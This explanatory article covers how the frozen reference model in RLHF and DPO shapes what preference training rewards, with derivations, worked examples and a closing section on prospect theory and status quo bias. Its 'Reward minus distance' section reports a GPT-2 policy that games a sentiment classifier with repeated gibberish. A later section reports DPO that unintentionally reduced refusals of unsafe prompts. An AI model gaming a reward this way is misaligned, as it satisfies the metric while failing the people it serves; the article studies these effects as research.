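# How the choice of reference model shapes what preference training counts as improvement

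## What is a reference model, and where does it enter preference training?

The language models behind chat assistants first learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In a later stage, preference training, developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. Most methods of preference training involve two language models, one whose weights change and a reference model whose weights normally stay fixed. The training objective compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers, so the reference model is the baseline from which training measures any change. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to make a reference model, which is to freeze a snapshot of the model taken just before preference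 training begins.

### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each available action a probability.

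Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with their natural logarithms, measured in nats. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log probability of about −4.6 nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

Between pretraining and preference training, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labelers wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness of imitation, which is that the SFT objective does not distinguish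 important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms.

### From preference pairs to a reward

Comparisons provide some of the missing information. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

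To learn from pairs, a developer needs some rule connecting "people chose this one" to a numerical score. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The model needs to use probabilities because people disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The model is still a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that it assumes consistent orderings, while real people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to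 A.

The formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer doesn't change any predicted choice, so comparisons alone can't determine a zero point for the reward. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the rewards so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

### Reward minus distance

If a developer trains a policy only to maximize its reward, the policy can learn to produce nonsense that scores highly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction, using a sentiment classifier to reward positive text. The trained model gave three quite different passages the same continuation, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The classifier rated it 99.97% positive.

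The classifier was trained on product reviews, so its scores were not useful for text that no reviewer would write. A reward model trained on human comparisons is likewise reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. Ziegler and colleagues also tried a bonus for randomness, to stop the model from settling on one string, but the output was still gibberish. The training needed to pull the model towards one that already wrote English.

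The usual pull is a penalty on KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Writing ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability of an answer:

KL(π ‖ ref) = the average of log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ), over answers y sampled from π

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. If the reference model splits them 50–50 and training moves the policy to 99–1, the divergence is about 0.64 nats. If the reference model starts at 99–1 and training moves the policy to 50–50, the divergence is about 1.61 nats. The penalty is small for dropping an answer that the reference model often gives, but large for making a rare answer common. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, the penalty rules it out. Language models rarely assign exact zeros,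 although, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small.

The standard objective of preference training puts the two parts together:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move to gain reward. The policy's score for a single answer is r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ). With β at 0.1, an answer with a reward of 2 that has become 5 nats more probable than under the reference model scores 1.5. Fixing this penalty per nat doesn't fix how far the policy ends up from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen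 divergence.

Researchers have given several reasons for the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues also wanted to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep answers coherent and relevant, so the reference model defined the parts of a good answer that the labels didn't cover. A later section considers whether the penalty is still justified once a model is fluent and its reward is sound.

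### Two routes to the same objective

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. First, the developer trains a reward model to predict people's choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Second, the developer trains the policy to score higher on that reward model, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. PPO also limits the size of each update so that one noisy batch cannot ruin the policy.

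The KL penalty, which is easy to confuse with PPO's limit on each update, discourages the policy from moving away from one fixed model throughout training. PPO's limit only keeps each update close to the policy just before it, so the policy can still drift far from where it started over thousands of updates.

The other route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler replacement for RLHF. It dispenses with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning. The starting point is a piece of algebra: the objective above has an exact solution, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models. (The next section works through the solution and its consequences.) Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, and so cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, the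 reward of an answer is

β log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) )

This is the log-ratio reward. It is positive if the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss for one preference pair, with c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(c|x) / ref(c|x) ) − β log( π(r|x) / ref(r|x) ) )

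The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become relative to the reference model, and the second measures the same thing for the rejected answer. Their difference, scaled by β, is the margin. The function σ turns the margin into a predicted chance that a person would pick the chosen answer, and −log makes the loss large when that chance is small. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin, and it gives the most weight to pairs where the rejected answer has the higher log-ratio reward.

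Suppose the reference model assigns the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 nats and the rejected one −35, so it strongly favours the rejected answer. If training starts from a copy of the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Every pair in the dataset starts at these values, whichever answer the reference model favours. After some training, the policy assigns the chosen answer −38 nats and the rejected one −37, so the log-ratios are +2 and −2. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.4, the predicted chance is 60% and the loss has fallen to 0.51. This counts as progress under the loss, although the policy is still about 2.7 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one.

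The same loss can be written as a function of the policy's gap between the two answers minus the reference model's gap. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference part as a constant offset for each example. In DPO, then, the reference model supplies two fixed numbers per preference pair. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends computing them once for the whole dataset and storing them, which halves peak memory use during training. This doesn't work in PPO, because the policy keeps generating new answers and the reference model has to process each of them.

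The two routes also apply the penalty differently. PPO applies it explicitly to answers the policy has just written. In DPO the penalty is implicit in the loss, and Raheja and Pochhi stress that it holds only at the exact solution and does not restrain the policy during the training that leads to it. They see this as a reason DPO overfits more easily.

Values of β also need care when compared across papers. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports that two well-known DPO models of 2023, Zephyr and Tulu 2, both used 0.1. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used 5, but its loss divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. For a 500-token answer, a β of 5 is therefore equivalent to 0.01 in the formula above, which is a looser setting than 0.1.

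### One checkpoint in three roles

The formulas don't specify which model should be the reference. In practice it has nearly always been the SFT model. The same checkpoint has usually also been the initial model, whose weights preference training starts from, and has generated the answers that people compared. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised models to sample the first summaries for labelers, initialise the policy, and provide the baseline in the KL penalty. Most of the comparison data for InstructGPT also came from supervised policies.

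It makes sense for the reference model to be the one that wrote the answers people judged, because staying near it means staying where the reward model has data. *Direct Preference Optimization* followed the same pattern. When the SFT model behind a public dataset was unavailable, it trained a substitute reference on the chosen answers to approximate the model that had written them.

Current practice has loosened one of these ties. Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage of its reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took every chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and every rejected answer from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, so neither answer came from the model being trained. The argument about staying near the data is much weaker here, because Olmo's SFT checkpoint may not often write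 anything resembling either answer.

The source of the answers can also affect the outcome of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled during the DPO stage. Starting from the SFT model, training only on the Qwen pairs produced a higher rate than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. This shows that the data can change the outcome even with the same starting checkpoint, but it does not isolate the effect of authorship, because the two datasets differ in how the labels were produced as well as in who wrote the answers.

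In most work, the initial model also serves as the reference model, often by default. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) documents this default in a widely used set of training tools. If the developer names no reference model, the software freezes a copy of the model DPO starts from. The study ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B both after SFT, with the SFT checkpoint as the reference, and directly from the pretrained model, with that model as the reference. A difference between two such runs could come from the better starting weights or from the changed reference model, and the results alone are not enough to determine which.

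The same ambiguity affects any claim that a better SFT model makes preference training work better. The gain might come from a stronger start, from a baseline against which different changes count as improvement, or from sampled answers that make more informative pairs. Separating these explanations requires changing one of the three roles while holding the other two fixed. Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 with models of about 7 billion parameters, keeping the initial model and the preference pairs the same and using a more capable model as the baseline. Other experiments have replaced the baseline partway through training or removed it. Together, these experiments provide evidence that the default setting cannot about how much of what preference training counts as improvement comes from the preferences and how much comes from the baseline model.

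## How can the same preferences teach different things under different reference models?

If training reaches the exact optimum of the standard objective, a short formula shows how the reference model influences the result. *Direct Preference Optimization* derives the formula in full, using little more than the rules for logarithms.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt x. The objective is to maximise the average of

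r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) )

over answers y sampled from the policy π. Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns this into minimising the average of

log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

log( π(y|x) / [ ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The average of this expression would be a KL divergence between the policy and the part in square brackets, if that part were a probability distribution. It isn't one yet, because its values don't generally add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), fixes this:

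Z(x) = the sum of ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers y

π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

We now minimise KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence has its minimum, zero, only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimal policy.

The optimum is a reweighted copy of the reference model. Each answer's weight is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. With β at 0.5, an extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 7.4. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Two developers who use the same reward and the same β but different reference models are therefore training towards different policies.

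Under the formula, an answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is a kind of average reward for the reference model's own answers. An answer that people preferred to the alternative they saw can still lose probability if the reference model often gives better answers.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the optimum and rearranging gives

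r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the log-ratio reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO therefore never has to compute Z(x), a sum over every possible answer.

Any term f(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way. Adding it to every answer's reward also doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies each answer's weight and the total Z(x) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β). Rewards that differ only by such a term form a family, and *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that each family contains exactly one reward of the log-ratio form, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability.

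Changing the reference model doesn't limit which preferences a sufficiently flexible policy can represent, but it changes which policy represents them. It also changes the log-ratio reward of a fixed policy. Each answer's reward shifts by β times the logarithm of the ratio of the old reference probability to the new one. This shift usually differs between answers, so it doesn't cancel when their rewards are compared.

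### The odds rule

Dividing the optimal probability of answer A by that of answer B removes Z(x):

π*(A) / π*(B) = ( ref(A) / ref(B) ) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

If a share α of raters prefers A, the Bradley-Terry model makes the reward difference log( α/(1−α) ). Substituting this gives

final odds = reference odds × ( α/(1−α) )^(1/β)

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) presents this rule as the outcome of perfect RLHF or DPO on accurate data about people's preferences.

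Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, odds of about 2.33, and the reference model's odds of giving A over B are 1:4. At β = 1, the final odds are 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58, so the trained policy still gives B more often. At β = 0.5, the raters' odds are squared and the final odds are 1.36, so the policy gives A more often. The table shows the trained policy's probability of giving A under three reference models, with the same 70% majority and a prompt that has only these two answers.

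| Reference model's probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, training on the same votes with three different reference models produces one policy that usually gives B, one that matches the raters' split, and one that gives A nine times out of ten. A lower β reduces the reference model's influence by exaggerating the majority's preference. At β = 0.1, the reference model hardly matters in this example, but the policy almost never gives the answer that 30% of people preferred.

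Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, reach the same rule directly from the DPO loss. They suppose that a dataset contains contradictory labels for one pair, a proportion p favouring A and the rest favouring B. The loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A equals p, and solving for the policy gives the odds rule. Their Theorem 4.3 then states when the optimal DPO policy favours the minority's answer:

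p^(1/β) × ref(A) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × ref(B)

In the example at β = 1, the left side is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the condition holds. The log-ratio reward still ranks A above B, as the majority does, because A has risen from 20% to 37%, for a reward of +0.61, and B has fallen from 80% to 63%, for a reward of −0.24. A developer who checked only these rewards would conclude that the model had learned the preference.

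The theorem contrasts DPO with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a method that trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. With equal weights on the two labels, each KTO update raises the odds of the majority's answer. The theorem makes KTO look slightly better than it is, because it compares the direction of a KTO step with DPO's end point, and DPO also raises those odds when it starts from the reference model. However, DPO has a stopping point that depends on the reference odds, while in this two-answer case the KTO loss keeps falling as the majority's answer becomes more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

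The reference model's role doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, drop it and assume instead that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. The optimal policy is then proportional to

ref(y|x) × ( chosen(y|x) / rejected(y|x) )^(1/β)

where chosen(y|x) and rejected(y|x) are the probabilities of drawing y as the chosen or the rejected answer. In one special case the reference model drops out. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model itself, the two cancel and the optimal policy simply reproduces the distribution of chosen answers.

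### Long answers

The odds can be far more extreme than the 1:4 in the example, because small differences per token accumulate over a long answer. If the reference model's log probabilities average 0.1 nats lower for A's tokens than for B's, and each answer has 200 tokens, the total gap is 20 nats, or odds of about 1 to 485 million.

Under the odds rule, training shifts the log-probability gap between the answers toward A by (1/β) × log(α/(1−α)) nats. For a 70% majority and β = 0.1, the shift is 8.5 nats. If B starts 20 nats ahead, the gap shrinks to 11.5 nats, and B is still about 100,000 times as likely as A. Making A more likely than B would require β below about 0.042, or a majority above 88% at the same β.

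These figures compare two exact strings, so they can make the reference model seem to limit behaviour more than it does. A model can express the same content in very many ways. If every polite answer has one reward and every rude answer another, the odds rule applies to the total probability of each group. A reference model may be polite one time in five even where one particular polite answer is millions of times less likely than one particular rude answer. The 20-nat gap matters much more for whether the policy ranks a pair correctly than for whether people will notice a change in the answers they receive.

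### How low the loss has to go

The odds rule requires the true share of raters who prefer each answer, but Chen and colleagues note that most datasets either have one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice. Taken literally, a single label means that 100% of raters prefer the chosen answer, which makes the final odds infinite. The DPO loss for such a pair has no minimum, so the pair's margin can keep growing as long as training continues, and the result depends on when training stops.

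Chen and colleagues work out how far it has to go. Let c be the reference model's log probability for the rejected answer minus its log probability for the chosen one, so that c is positive when the reference model has the order wrong. The DPO margin is β times the sum of c and the policy's own gap in favour of the chosen answer. The policy ranks the pair correctly when its own gap is at least zero, so the margin has to reach βc. In terms of the loss, the ranking is correct if and only if

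loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours the rejected answer by c = 20 nats, the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.127 before the chosen answer moves ahead. With c = 50, it must fall to 0.007. The pair in the previous section, with reference log probabilities of −40 and −35, has c = 5 and a threshold of 0.474, so a loss of 0.51 still left the rejected answer ahead. If the reference model already favours the chosen answer by 20 nats, the loss could rise to 2.13 before the chosen answer lost its lead.

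The same loss can therefore accompany a right or a wrong ranking, depending on the reference model. Training can greatly reduce the average loss over a dataset by widening the margins on pairs that were already in the right order. Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a public dataset of human preferences. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

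### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when both log-ratios do. Suppose training moves the chosen answer in the earlier pair from −40 to −45 nats and the rejected one from −35 to −50. The log-ratios are then −5 and −15, the margin at β = 0.1 is 1, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The policy now ranks the pair correctly but is about 150 times less likely than before to give the preferred answer.

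*Rethinking DPO* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example in which the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero drives the loss to its lowest values, almost regardless of the chosen answer's probability.

Several groups reported in 2024 that the probability of preferred answers often falls during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and investigated where the lost probability goes. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless, as when training Llama-3-8B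 to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

In Razin and colleagues' explanation, the model computes an internal vector for the prompt and scores each possible next token by how well that token's own vector aligns with it. A DPO step on one pair pushes the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the chosen token is "No" and the rejected token is "Never", the subtraction removes what they share, including most of what makes "No" a negative answer. The remaining direction may align better with "Yes". For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers gained probability in the groups with low scores,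 but lost more probability the higher the score was. Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that pairs with few differences in wording caused this loss, but a measure of wording overlap did not predict it in these tests.

In a safety-training experiment, Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers to each unsafe prompt, and always labelled a refusal as preferable to compliance. Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. DPO still reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most dissimilar answers prevented the drop.

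These experiments show a limit to a result from Pan and colleagues, who prove in an idealized setting that a DPO step does not change the probability of an answer missing from the dataset. The result holds only if training can adjust each answer separately. In a real network the answers share parameters, so training moves probability to answers that no rater has seen.

Some loss of probability is consistent with the exact optimum, which gives any answer whose reward is below β log Z(x) a lower probability than the reference model does. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that a single DPO training step raises the probability of an answer whose true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current model. Neither condition explains why a safety-trained model would move from refusals to compliance.

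Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset. Each answer's contribution to that penalty is lowest when its probability is 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, every optimum of the second objective cuts the probability of each answer in the dataset to 1/e of its reference value or less. Both objectives give the same loss, so minimising it doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near the reference model overall.

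Pipano and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries for four passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With an alternative loss, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model as an answer's probability falls, the win rate stayed near 51% throughout. DPO was slightly ahead after one pass, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment used a β of only 0.01, so DPO's decline may be steeper than under more typical settings.

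*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also reports that the preferred and rejected answers both lost probability in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, even as the margin between them grew. The lost probability moved to outputs the model was already confident in. According to the overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies found that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct, so probability taken from a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one.

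One remedy uses the reference model as a floor. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives the extra term that Pal and colleagues add to the DPO loss in their variant, DPOP:

weight × max( 0, log( ref(c|x) / π(c|x) ) )

where c is now the chosen answer. The term is zero while the chosen answer is at least as likely as under the reference model, and grows once it becomes less likely. Pal and colleagues used weights from 5 to 500. *Rethinking DPO* finds that the term doesn't fully solve the problem, since a small enough probability for the rejected answer can still outweigh the penalty.

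### When the policy can't reach the optimum

The derivation of π* assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible answers, so it can't adjust each answer's probability independently. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what DPO does in that case. Among the log-ratio rewards that the policy can produce, DPO selects the one whose predicted choices are closest to people's, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. These weights affect which reward DPO selects unless the policy can produce the true reward.

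Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by making θ positive, at about 0.1 when β = 10. The first answer rises to 36.7%, the best answer falls to 30.1%, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the first answer and the second, θ is about −0.05, the best answer rises to 35.0% and the average reward increases. Only the mix of comparisons differs between the two cases; people's preferences, the reference model and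 β are the same. More labels in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would make θ negative in both cases.

The reference model also helps determine which rewards a limited policy can produce at all, because log-ratio rewards measure movement away from it. The analysis relies on a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a one-parameter policy is far more rigid than a language model. Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds an adjustable offset to each answer's reward to absorb what the policy can't represent. Llama-3.1-8B trained with AuxDPO on a general preference dataset reached 39.3% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% with ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. The gain is consistent with their theory, but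 the offsets also make the loss more flexible in general, so the result doesn't show how much of DPO's shortfall in real models comes from rewards the policy can't represent.

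## What are reference-dependent preferences and status quo bias in people?

People also judge outcomes against a baseline, a habit that economists and psychologists have studied for nearly half a century. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, does not account for this. It assumes that a person assigns a value to each possible final state, such as total wealth after a bet, multiplies each value by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest sum. Under this theory, someone who ends the day with $10,000 should value that amount equally whether they started with $9,000 or $11,000. If the starting point changes the valuation, the person's preferences are reference-dependent. Status quo bias is a more specific pattern, in which people favour the current or default option more than its merits warrant.

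### Gains and losses instead of final wealth

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which aims to describe how people actually choose between gambles. They proposed that people value changes from a reference point, usually what they have now. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, extended the theory to gambles with any number of outcomes and fitted a formula for the value of a change x:

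v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss

When α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further it lies from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. When λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. The estimates came from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

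With these numbers, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of $200 has a value of 105.9, so the second hundred adds only 48.4. A loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. A coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 pays $25 on average. But winning $150 has a value of 82.2, so the flip's value is half of 82.2 minus half of 129.5, or −23.6, and the theory predicts that a typical participant would refuse it.

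Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. People overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. Under the 1992 estimates, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance as about 79%. The students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. Combined with the value function, this weighting makes people seek risk when a gain is unlikely, as with a lottery ticket, and avoid it when a gain is likely. For losses, people avoid risk when the loss is unlikely and seek it when the loss is likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

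An even chance also gets less weight than 0.5, about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. Using all the median estimates, the model predicts that people would accept a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could win them about $274. When the students faced that choice directly, their median answer was $202. Tversky and Kahneman call estimating such a complex model problematic and rely more on the pattern of choices than on the parameters. The figure of 2.25 is best treated as a rough fit to a small sample, though later writers often quote it as if it were a constant.

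The same experiment gives more direct evidence of a reference point. The students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger amount. To accept the extra $30 of possible loss, they wanted the possible win to rise by $62. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to the fixed amounts, so that every outcome was a gain, the students wanted only $29 more in the higher outcome to accept the same $30 drop in the lower one. A $70 change in wealth is too small to explain this difference, but it was enough to remove any possibility of a loss.

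### Possessions and trade-offs

Loss aversion can also affect choices that involve no risk. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) describes choices between options that differ on several attributes. A person counts each attribute as a gain or a loss from the reference point, and the central assumption is that disadvantages have more impact than advantages.

Suppose one job pays $5,000 a year more and another saves an hour's commuting a day, and a newcomer finds the two equally attractive. If losses count twice as much as gains, someone already in the better-paid job stays, because giving up $5,000 feels like losing $10,000 and the saved hour is worth only $5,000 to them. Someone in the job with the shorter commute also stays, because giving up the hour feels like losing $10,000 and the raise is only $5,000. The two people have the same tastes, and each would have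 kept the other job if they had started in it.

The model also predicts that owners will ask more for an object than buyers will pay, a pattern the economist Richard Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist who bought Bordeaux wine at $10 a bottle and, when its auction price reached $200, would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another. For an owner whose reference point is the full cellar, selling a bottle is a loss, which weighs more than the gain from buying one.

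### Experiments on the status quo

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias and ran the first controlled experiments on it. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), they gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly in the first year of an MBA. Each question described a decision with two to four options, and each student answered only one version of a given question. In the neutral version of one question, for example, students read that they had inherited cash and had to choose an investment. In the other versions, they read that they had inherited a portfolio already invested in one of the options, and that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. The options were the same throughout, but each was the status quo in a different version.

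The table shows how often students chose five of the options in the four-option versions.

| Option | Neutral | As the status quo | When another option was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 70% of a safety budget on cars, 30% on highways | 18% | 52% | 16% |
| Red car | 22% | 53% | 15% |
| Municipal bonds | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| College job on the East Coast | 52% | 65% | 29% |
| Shares in a moderate-risk company | 32% | 39% | 29% |

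The groups were small, with between 23 and 46 students in the neutral versions shown here, so single rows are noisy. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations:

share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share as an alternative = 0.83 × neutral share

These are the shares that would result if 17% of people kept the status quo whatever it was and everyone else chose as they would from a neutral list. An option that half the students would choose from a neutral list gets about 59% when it is the status quo, and one that a quarter would choose gets about 38%, so unpopular options gain the most. The equations describe only the totals, and many other mixtures of individual behaviour would produce the same totals.

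Some questions measured the effect of the status quo in other ways. In one, students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when its previous allocation was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. The previous allocation influenced their choices, but they moved a long way from it. In a two-stage task, students leased a fleet of aircraft for a year and then chose again under a different economic forecast. In the version designed as the clearest test, 87% chose a large fleet when a good forecast came first, compared with 66% when it followed a bad year. Two of the four versions showed no significant effect.

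All of these choices were hypothetical, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real ones. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, but only about 3% normally did. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43% of people who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 23% of recent enrollees. The other age groups showed similar gaps. New employees serve as a control group because they have no current plan, and comparing people of similar age removes one difference between the groups. The comparison doesn't account for the burden of switching, which may include finding a new doctor. When Harvard added a cheaper Blue Cross plan that kept the free choice of physician, hundreds of existing members moved to it in the first year.

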